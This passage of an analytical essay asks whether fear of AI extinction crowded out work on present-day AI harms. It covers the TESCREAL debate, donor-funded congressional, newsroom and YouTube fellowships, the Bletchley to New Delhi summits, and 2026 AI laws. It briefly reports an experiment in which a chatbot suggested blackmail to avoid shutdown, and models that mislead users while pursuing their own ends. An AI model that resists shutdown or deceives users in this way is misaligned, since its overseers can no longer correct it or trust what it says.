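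Torres also argues that some longtermists are "pro-extinctionists" in the ordinary sense of the word. These longtermists count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches its full potential, but they include any enhanced or digital descendants in "humanity". They could therefore say that humanity had survived even if *Homo sapiens* had died out. Readers of longtermist books should check which meaning the author has in mind. But the argument doesn't apply to everyone who fears extinction, since Jacob Coxon, for example, meant people when he warned that AI could kill everyone.

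The main objection to the label "TESCREAL" is that it groups together people who disagree. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan says the label covers a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether it is informative. It includes an effective altruist who pays for deworming pills in Kenya and a transhumanist who hopes to live forever. It also includes Altman, who is trying to build superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop him. We can't predict which AI laws someone would support just from knowing that they are a "TESCREAList".

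Gebru and Torres partly answer this. They write that many people at AI companies reject these ideas or don't know how close they are to them, and Torres has friends at DeepMind who are critical of them. Their thesis is about the ideas that started and still drive the race, not about every engineer. Torres also argues that builders and doomers share a vision of the future. In Torres's account, even Yudkowsky wants AGI as soon as possible, because it would make us immortal and let us reach the stars, and fears only that we aren't ready.

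Ahmed defends the acronym for a different reason. She thinks critics need a name for connections that members play down, and she and her colleagues have seen forum posts that advise people not to mention a project's links with effective altruism. She also recommends the work of Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a public side of effective altruism, with causes such as animal welfare, from a core whose beliefs about AI are harder to win support for.

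The answer fits the history of the companies, but it doesn't justify using the label against individuals, and the claim about what doomers want seems too neat. Most of the safety researchers in Field's small sample thought humanity should build AGI "eventually, but not soon", which doesn't fit the description of a race. Much of the thesis's detail comes from Torres's ten years inside the movement, but former members of any movement may remember it as more unified than it was. Torres told Sirius of being "really critical" of transhumanism on first encountering it in the mid-2000s, so even Torres argued with the movement before joining it.

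### Complaints from inside

Some of the same criticisms come from people who work on AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who fear extinction built their own intellectual ecosystem and avoided academia's drawbacks, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Several experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* wanted more contact with universities, partly because research in their field gets less peer review. Some also thought their colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists, whose work overlaps with theirs in technology and policy.

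One member of the community who read these complaints had heard that ethicists were uncooperative when alignment researchers approached them, but wondered whether the alignment researchers were simply bad at building coalitions. Gebru and her co-authors had dismissed the fear of extinction as fantasy, so it would not be surprising if ethicists were unreceptive, though that would not excuse safety researchers from reading the ethicists' papers.

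A more damaging complaint came from two researchers who criticised the study of existential risk from within and argued for more democratic control over it. They said colleagues had demanded an extraordinary standard of proof from them but readily adopted ideas that suited the field's outlook. Their example was differential technological development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, which they said had spread with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. If they are right, the community checks unwelcome conclusions more strictly than welcome ones, and its members' agreement about AI is weaker evidence as a result. Authors often feel that reviewers treated them harshly, though, so it would be useful to compare the comments on the two researchers' paper with those on papers the field liked.

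## Donor money for congressional fellows, reporters and video creators

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI catastrophe, was paying for staff who worked on AI in Congress. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gives away the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Donors with similar fears have also paid for reporters in newsrooms and for videos on YouTube. Critics object that this money draws attention away from present-day harms. That could happen if donors took grants away from people who work on those harms, or if they used new money to change what legislators, editors and viewers think about.

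### Fellows in congressional offices

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that ran the programme, trains people who know about AI or biotechnology and helps them find posts of a year or two in government or at think tanks. Fellows and hosts choose each other. Most fellows get a base salary of $105,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). A 1970 law lets non-profits pay people who work in government.

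In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) summarised Politico's findings for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him write AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had plans for licensing AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

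The placements and the funding are well documented. Open Philanthropy's website lists a $2,869,940 grant for the first class of fellows, so Lazzaro's word "covertly" seems too strong. But a lobbyist or voter who met a senator's aide might not have known who paid the aide's salary.

It is much less clear what the fellows did with their positions. Politico wrote that they had close ties to a network pushing Washington towards long-term risks, "a focus critics fear will divert Congress from more immediate rules". The Daily Caller News Foundation then reported this fear as fact, writing that the fellows were there "to shift policy focus to the existential risk of the technology". Lazzaro's summary doesn't mention any bill that a fellow changed. Where the fellows worked isn't strong evidence either, because the senators in charge of AI legislation are the most likely to want an AI expert.

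According to Tani's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025), Politico also said that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told the Chronicle that the foundation had incubated the programme but that he ran it independently. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. His examples of fellows' work included auditing AI tools for equity and helping to run a free COVID test programme. Horizon's funding rule doesn't prevent donors from supporting it in the hope that its recruits will share their outlook.

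The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. It counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Its best evidence of influence concerns limits on selling advanced chips to China. One fellow supported such limits at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted another, introduced a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Even if the fellow helped, that wouldn't bear out the fear of the critics in Politico that fellows would distract Congress from restricting tech firms, because export limits restrict Nvidia.

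The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes a similar case about the White House. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden administration and hired a colleague, Benjamin Buchanan, who helped design the chip limits. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged President Trump to keep them. Senator Ted Cruz argued that such appointees might be serving their funders instead of the public. Buchanan replied that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Even then, the donor helps one set of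 opinions reach the White House more easily than others.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", which better describes a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. According to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for the programme's AI fellows in Congress. Stretton's principle that nobody should work on a policy in which their funder has an interest applies to both programmes. Congress could deal with this by paying for its own experts, and Zwetsloot also wants government to have permanent in-house expertise.

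### Reporters in newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters for three months and places them in a newsroom for nine. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists CBS News, MIT Technology Review and Time among past hosts. *Fund AI Journalism That Holds Power Accountable*, the center's appeal for donations, mentions a stipend of up to $70,000. The center also publishes Transformer. The center has received about $26 million since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of the money, and the investor Jaan Tallinn gave 8%.

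In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, also funds Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC added a disclosure, which it should have included from the start. But Tani's account suggests that OpenAI did not dispute the reporting itself, and Manifund puts the institute's gift at $150,000, less than 1% of Tarbell's income.

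Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at several host newsrooms told Tani that their editors supervise the fellows. One fellow, the law professor Kevin Frazier, was free to write that the 2023 pause letter "ultimately did nothing to slow AI's momentum". Frazier's *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024) is fairly respectful of the community but doesn't flatter it. These safeguards apply to individual stories, but not to the donors' most basic choice, which is to pay for reporters who cover AI rather than, say, housing.

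The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accuses fellows of amplifying the donors' concerns. Its reporter reviewed articles by the 2025 class and found stories on chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models and the energy that data centres use. The reporter also found coverage of models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, the only subject listed that is close to the argument that AI could cause extinction. The Examiner didn't count the articles on each subject, so the proportions are unknown. Still, donors who fear extinction seem to have paid for a good deal of reporting on present-day harms, the opposite of what we would expect if they were distracting from those harms. The Examiner's evidence better supports a different complaint, that the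 fellowship produces negative coverage of AI.

A free reporter is also tempting for a newsroom that is short of money. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. A fellow who adds to the staff lets a newsroom cover AI without cutting other coverage, but if an editor hires a fellow instead of keeping a reporter who covered policing or welfare, the newsroom loses other stories, possibly including some about AI in those areas.

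OpenAI funds journalism too. In September 2026 it promised another $10 million, half of it in product credits, to fellowships that help local newsrooms with AI (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026). A week later Tarbell also pledged $10 million, to fund AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, 2026). Axios's *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) discloses that OpenAI helps pay for Axios's own expansion into several cities. A media ethics specialist whom Tani asked about Tarbell declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

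### Video creators

By spring 2026 some safety groups had decided that persuading elites was not enough. The Seismic Foundation, where marketing veterans work on AI safety, had found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, reprinted from The Washington Post, describes how these groups turned to people who already had an audience.

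The Frame Fellowship brought about a dozen creators to the Bay Area for eight weeks. Its advertisement promised flights, housing, meals, a stipend and help with production. In return, 60% of what the fellows made during those weeks had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, was born in Kenya, lived mostly in London, and had a largely female audience. She posted mainly about AI and jobs, and said being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room".

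This programme displaces other content, at least for eight weeks. Some of the fellows had been climate activists, and one had made videos about romance novels. A climate activist who switches to AI may spend less time on pollution, including pollution from data centres. But none of the fellows in the Post's report had been making videos about biased algorithms.

ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays established channels for collaborations and sponsorships. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of SciShow, a popular science programme hosted by Hank Green, drew 1.8 million.

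That ratio exaggerates what the money achieved. SciShow has a large audience whatever the subject, so many of those people would have watched an episode about something else. Nor does watching the episode mean that they changed their minds. Green took the sponsorship and still told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, explained at the Frame event how to win an audience. He had made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from further down in the company's paper, and then it got 10 million views. Because the scarier word can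 draw so many more viewers, funders who care about accuracy would need to check titles as well as scripts.

People who want faster AI development use the same method. AI Directory, summarising a report in WIRED, describes a campaign by a political group with links to AI executives. In one of the campaign's videos, a lifestyle influencer stood in front of an American flag and called for investment in "American-made AI". Viewers often can't tell whether a video like this, or one warning about extinction, is an advertisement or a personal opinion.

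### How much goes to each kind of harm

The Post reports that tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Gary Marcus guessed that doomers have raised close to a billion. The average over ten years is between $20 million a year, if the Post meant at least $200 million, and $100 million a year, if Marcus is right. The present rate is probably higher. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that one safety organisation, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

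Work on present-day harms seems to have no comparable funding total. Much of it takes place in universities, legal charities, unions and newsrooms, whose budgets rarely list AI separately. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more ethics papers than safety papers at the conferences they studied, so ethics research must receive substantial funding, even if most of the money never appears in a list of AI grants.

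The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports reporting, runs fellowships on AI and human rights. By its fourth round, its *AI Accountability Network* had supported 35 fellows in 29 countries, reporting on subjects such as governments' use of AI in welfare. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine more, from countries including Malawi, Indonesia and Colombia, who get up to $25,000 each. It also accuses Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing stories about extinction.

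Tarbell's 16 fellows in 2025 could have received up to $1.12 million in stipends, about five times the $225,000 available to Pulitzer's nine fellows. Tarbell's total income has averaged about $5 million a year, more than 20 times Pulitzer's $225,000, but that compares one organisation's whole income with a single item of another's spending. Tarbell had fewer than twice as many fellows as Pulitzer. The gap might disappear if the work were classified by subject instead of donor, because a Tarbell fellow's article on deepfakes would then be counted with Pulitzer's stories.

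Even so, safety donors can afford larger grants. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first grant from Tarbell's new fund was $480,000 for a single NPR video podcast. That is more than twice what all nine Pulitzer fellows combined can get.

Any count that includes Horizon has similar problems. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Some of the money paid for fellows in biotechnology and at least one in space policy. Nearly half came through two funds that pass on money for other donors, so an outsider can't tell how much came from people who fear extinction.

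### What the companies spend

AI companies and their investors also pay for influence, and much of that money goes towards preventing regulation. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that in a more recent year Meta spent $26 million, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them. Meta spent about as much on lobbying that year as Tarbell has received in total since 2022. Meta and Google together spent about four times Horizon's average yearly income.

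These totals also need careful reading, because they cover every subject the companies lobby on, including tax and competition, and because Anthropic has supported some rules for AI. They are much larger than what believers have spent on fellows or reporters, but not obviously larger than all grants for AI safety, most of which pay for things other than politics.

Lobbying totals also exclude election spending. Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump have backed super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, to minimize restrictions on the industry. David Sacks has started his own super PAC. AI safety supporters are also putting money into political races, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Money also goes to think tanks. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the Searchlight Institute,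 which urges Democrats to regulate AI lightly, had not disclosed the members of a board that included a donor with a stake in Nvidia.

These companies have a more obvious motive than Horizon's donors to stop Congress from passing rules on discrimination or surveillance. A firm that sells hiring software loses money if a law makes it liable for bias. Moskovitz gains nothing from biased hiring software, though he profited from Anthropic. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million when he transferred it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

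### Where the money would otherwise have gone

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in several of these cases. Its other grants suggest that if Moskovitz and Tuna had never worried about AI, it would have spent the money on more mosquito nets rather than on audits of hiring software. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) thanks it for 15 years of support, including its largest grant yet, in August 2026, for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving has also promised the charity a share of its future gains from AI investments.

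One could object that the money would have been better spent on malaria nets, since funding AI safety instead may lead to more deaths. The people who lose out would then be children in the Congo rather than people whom AI is already harming.

Stretton and Cruz both object to the donors' influence, but neither names an ethics group that lost a grant to a safety group. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability, told the Post that the large sums going to opposing camps have polarised the field. She thinks policymakers now either embrace "AI safety" or, like the Trump administration, push back against it, while civil rights need more attention. If she is right, safety donors could harm her cause without diverting any money from it, though the industry's spending would also be partly responsible. Testing her claim would require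 looking at what legislators did.

We can't infer much about newer donors from the evidence on Moskovitz and Tuna. Stan reported in September 2026 that a further $40 billion a year for AI safety might depend on two stock-market listings. Chen (2026) writes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had gone public by late November. Chen counts employees of the leading AI companies among the field's funders and worries that a crash in AI shares would hurt most of its donors at once. Many of these employees have only just become rich and have no 15-year record of giving to malaria charities. A safety group that wins one of them over might be getting money that the donor would otherwise have given to an ethics group or a malaria charity, or spent on a house.

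## The Bletchley summit and the laws that followed

On 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The summit focused on dangers from the most advanced systems, and unions and human rights groups complained that the people AI was already harming had no say. Later summits focused less on catastrophic risks, while legislators in the United States and Europe passed laws on both catastrophic and existing harms, then delayed or replaced some of them. This record is better evidence than any donor's budget of whether concern about extinction crowded out other concerns.

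### The agenda and the guest list

In its public introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government said the talks would focus on the risks of misuse, such as someone using AI to prepare a biological attack, and of losing control over advanced systems. It also acknowledged bias, misinformation and mass automation, but thought existing international bodies and national policies could deal with them better.

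Limiting the scope of a two-day meeting is reasonable if other bodies cover what it leaves out. The Council of Europe, for example, was drafting a treaty on AI and human rights, which Britain, the United States and the European Union signed in 2024. But Britain's domestic policy relied on a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law.

Critics also distrusted the term "frontier AI". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. Strait called "frontier model" a moving target that "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention". His criticism fits the definition used by four AI companies, which covered only models better than any that existed. The British definition covered models that "match or exceed" the best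 of the day, so it included the model behind ChatGPT but generally not a crude program for sorting job applications.

The guest list, another page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and no trade unions. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list includes the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy, as well as the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded.

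Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, organised it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), written by Connected by Data's policy officer, quotes the letter at length. The signatories objected to a "closed door event" preoccupied with existential risk from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote about people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, lenders profiling people by postcode, biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

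The complaint about exclusion is strongest for workers. The TUC, whose member unions represent 5.5 million people, did not get a place at the summit, while Palantir and Salesforce did. The complaint is weaker for civil society as a whole, since Mozilla and AI Now signed the letter but were also on the guest list. The letter's description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" is about right. Stephanie Hare overstated the exclusion when she called civil society "noticeably absent" in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*.

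The signatories argued to Sunak that dealing with today's harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Huw Price had made a similar point against Nature's editors.

### What the governments promised

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In one paragraph they listed human rights, fairness, accountability, privacy and bias among the issues they called "critically important". In the next they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

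Fortune (2023) described the declaration's passage on rights and fairness as "broad strokes". The passage on catastrophe was hardly more precise, but the governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop safety tests, support an international research network and meet again. On bias, they welcomed the efforts of other bodies. The two kinds of harm got similar space in the declaration's description of the problem, but far more of the planned work concerned catastrophe.

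Four of the eight roundtables on the first day were about risks, and only one of those four dealt mainly with harm to society. The chairs' conclusions, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), might surprise critics of the summit, because the group on society used much more alarming language than the group on loss of control. The group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build one that escaped human oversight. It added that nobody had enough evidence to rule this out, and it raised the possibility of pausing some development. The group on society concluded that existing systems already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

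### Kamala Harris's speech

Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, used the word "existential" in the same way that day at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) first accepted that cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then asked about an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father in prison because of a biased facial recognition match.

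The argument depends on two meanings of "existential". Losing a health plan might kill the man, and his death would be as final for him as extinction, but other people would survive to correct the algorithm. Harris didn't deny the difference. She wanted governments to deal with the "full spectrum" of risk, including threats to individuals. Her examples are a good answer to anyone who thinks a danger must reach everybody before a government acts. Whittaker makes the same argument, but also suggests that people who fear AI extinction care only about the privileged.

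Harris also announced a US AI Safety Institute, which would test models, and a $200 million pledge from ten philanthropies for purposes that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. The foundations may already have planned to spend some of it, but a pledge of that size in the same week as Bletchley weakens the claim that concern about catastrophe was taking all the money and attention.

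### Paris, London and New Delhi

Companies made voluntary safety commitments at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. By the third, in Paris in February 2025, the title no longer included "safety". The Paris statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, is mainly about access to AI, innovation, jobs and energy use. It welcomes a new observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on AI's effects on work. Its short paragraph on safety mostly praises the earlier summits. Experts quoted in Transformer's *Leaked* had called a draft of the statement a "wasted opportunity".

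The Paris summit gave more attention to work and less to catastrophe, which was part of what the unions had wanted in 2023. But its final statement never mentions discrimination, surveillance or policing.

The United States and Britain did not sign. JD Vance, Harris's successor, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He also referred derisively to Harris's speech, according to an Associated Press report in The Journal. Harris had used "safety" to cover wrongful imprisonment as well as bioweapons, so by mocking her use of the word, Vance dismissed both concerns.

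Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to The Independent, Sunak had set it up to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the renamed institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department would handle through other programmes. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the change worried him. The AI Now Institute criticised the turn towards defence.

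This is the clearest case of a government dropping a present-day harm, bias, from the agenda of an institution that kept working on catastrophe. In his letter, Kyle cites a report led by Yoshua Bengio and warns that danger might come "from the models themselves". But he doesn't seem to have dropped bias because of fears about extinction. The institute's new priorities were national security and crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present-day harms. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Fortune (2025) that the focus had been on security "from the start". If so, Kyle removed a promise to work on bias more than any actual work.

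In February 2026 India hosted the fourth summit. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), available from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, covers cheaper access, skills, science and energy efficiency, and mostly "takes note" of voluntary schemes. It mentions neither catastrophic harm nor bias, discrimination or surveillance. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed this declaration.

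*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who said that delegates had discussed risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" in the corridors, but that these never reached the official outcome. Child safety and loss of control were both left out, so neither can have displaced the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told delegates that his government rejected centralised oversight of AI. He encouraged other countries to build on American technology instead.

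### Harms outside the rich countries

Arthur Gwagwa and Warmhold Mollema, philosophers at Utrecht University, had warned in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) that rich countries would decide which dangers counted. They argue that without a global agreement, rules for AI will follow the interests of the countries that make it. Countries in the Global South, which mostly buy it, would suffer two injustices. The first is cultural imposition, in which they have to accept foreign rules and systems built around foreign values. The second is hermeneutical injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for when people can't make part of their experience understood because their society's shared ideas leave it out.

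Gwagwa and Mollema's example of the first is a chatbot with a female persona that brings new expectations of women into African communities, as colonial rule once did. A safety test written in California might not cover this. They also think people's idea of the "worst case" depends on their culture. It could be a paper-clip superintelligence or control by a few foreign companies. They want the United Nations to broker agreement on the main harms and benefits, and then on common standards.

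Bletchley partly supports them. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the declaration, which described the risks of AI. But on the second day a smaller and richer group of governments met ten AI companies to discuss safety testing, and the participants listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) include no country from Africa or Latin America.

The criticism also applies to the AI ethics agenda, because Gwagwa and Mollema compare exporting legislation to colonial practice, and that would include European rules on discrimination. The criticism is less convincing as a reason to doubt that AI could cause extinction, though a country's culture might affect how much it should spend on preventing extinction rather than on clean water.

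The New Delhi summit was the first of these summits in the Global South, and the Indian government used it to seek investment and wider access to AI. AI companies promised to test their systems in more languages, which answers part of Gwagwa and Mollema's complaint. But the declaration has nothing about content moderators or people under surveillance. Including Kenya or India in a summit doesn't ensure that the people being harmed there are represented, because their government may want investment from the company that underpays them, or want the surveillance system for itself.

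### The laws in December 2026

None of these declarations is binding. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe three binding state laws, all aimed at the largest developers and mainly at catastrophic risk. The table lists them alongside four laws on present-day harms.

| Law | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
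| New York RAISE Act | Developers publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Businesses that use AI in important decisions about people must meet duties that include human review | January 2027, replacing a 2024 law that never took effect |
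| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit must manage risks, check their data and allow human oversight | Originally August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for these uses |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms remove non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request | Removal duty since May 2026 |
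| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine and have a procedure for suicidal users | In force since January 2026 |

The catastrophic-risk laws are mild given that they address disasters that could kill thousands. California's law requires companies to publish a plan but does not let the state block a model's release. The bill Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

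Opponents weakened California's approach before it became law and Colorado's afterwards. Colorado's 2024 act aimed to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by placing obligations on developers (PYMNTS, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation*, 2026). Legislators postponed it, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan calls the new version narrower but still significant (*A view from DC*, 2026). PYMNTS can fairly call this a refinement, but the original act did not help anyone whom a biased system denied a loan in the meantime.

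Even the narrower law may not start smoothly. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the old act in April 2026 and that enforcement was still suspended in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked the state to wait at least a year after publishing its final rules before applying them. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

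Narrower laws passed more easily. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which covers fake nude pictures of real people, by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it. Almost nobody wants to defend such pictures, whereas a broader AI law affects every bank and employer that automates decisions.

### Did one agenda displace the other?

The New York and Illinois laws on catastrophic risk are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law and California's privacy rules on automated decisions. All three states with a catastrophic-risk law have also acted on present-day harms. Illinois has restricted the use of AI in employment since January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, and New York has a law on companion chatbots. This suggests that legislators can attend to both kinds of harm, but it is weak evidence, because these legislatures might have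 passed even more on discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The case for shared opponents is stronger. In a post for the Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) praised Vance's Paris speech for not treating AI as "inherently a safety issue", and the following year the Chamber tried to delay Colorado's rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws of either kind, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The industry also directed its political spending against regulation in general.

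But the two sets of opponents overlap only partly. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* lists banks among those pressing Colorado, and banks have little reason to fight a law about frontier models. Anthropic supported SB 53. Musk signed the pause letter and backed the California bill that Newsom vetoed, but his company later challenged Colorado's discrimination law in court. A person can fear catastrophe and still oppose rules on bias, and that opposition may harm those rules more than any distraction does.

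Without the fear of extinction, Sunak probably would not have held a summit at Bletchley, but he would not necessarily have held one about people sacked by algorithms instead. In Colorado, businesses complained about costs and deadlines, and they would have done so even if nobody had signed an open letter in 2023. Fear of extinction most plausibly displaced other concerns where places or time were strictly limited. Bletchley, for example, had room for about 100 people and two days of talks, and one of those places could have gone to a union official.

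Merve Hickok worries that the politics of "AI safety" has made civil rights harder to defend. In Paris, Vance could dismiss Harris's concern for a wrongly imprisoned father along with everything else called safety, which gives Hickok's view some support. But the Trump administration evidently objects to some civil rights protections even when they aren't called safety, since Trump's order of December 2025 attacks Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" on the ground that it might force AI models to give false answers.

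## Counting which AI harms the news reports

The main evidence on whether the distraction claim is true of the press comes from researchers' counts of the harms reported in thousands of articles. In the most detailed count, about one in 14 articles that reported a harm from AI mentioned an existential one.

### Twenty-seven countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched a database of online news for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They used 41 search terms, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and kept articles from national outlets that a ratings site had assessed for political leaning. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could retrieve only 42,853 articles, about a quarter of those they had selected. OpenAI's GPT-4o then summarised each harm in a sentence, which gave 47,731 harms from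 16,312 articles.

Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms by hand. They started from a list of risks drawn from government and company policies and added categories, including existential risk, for harms that didn't fit. GPT-4o sorted the rest. The researchers reported results for the six categories in which GPT-4o had identified at least 70% of the cases they had found by hand.

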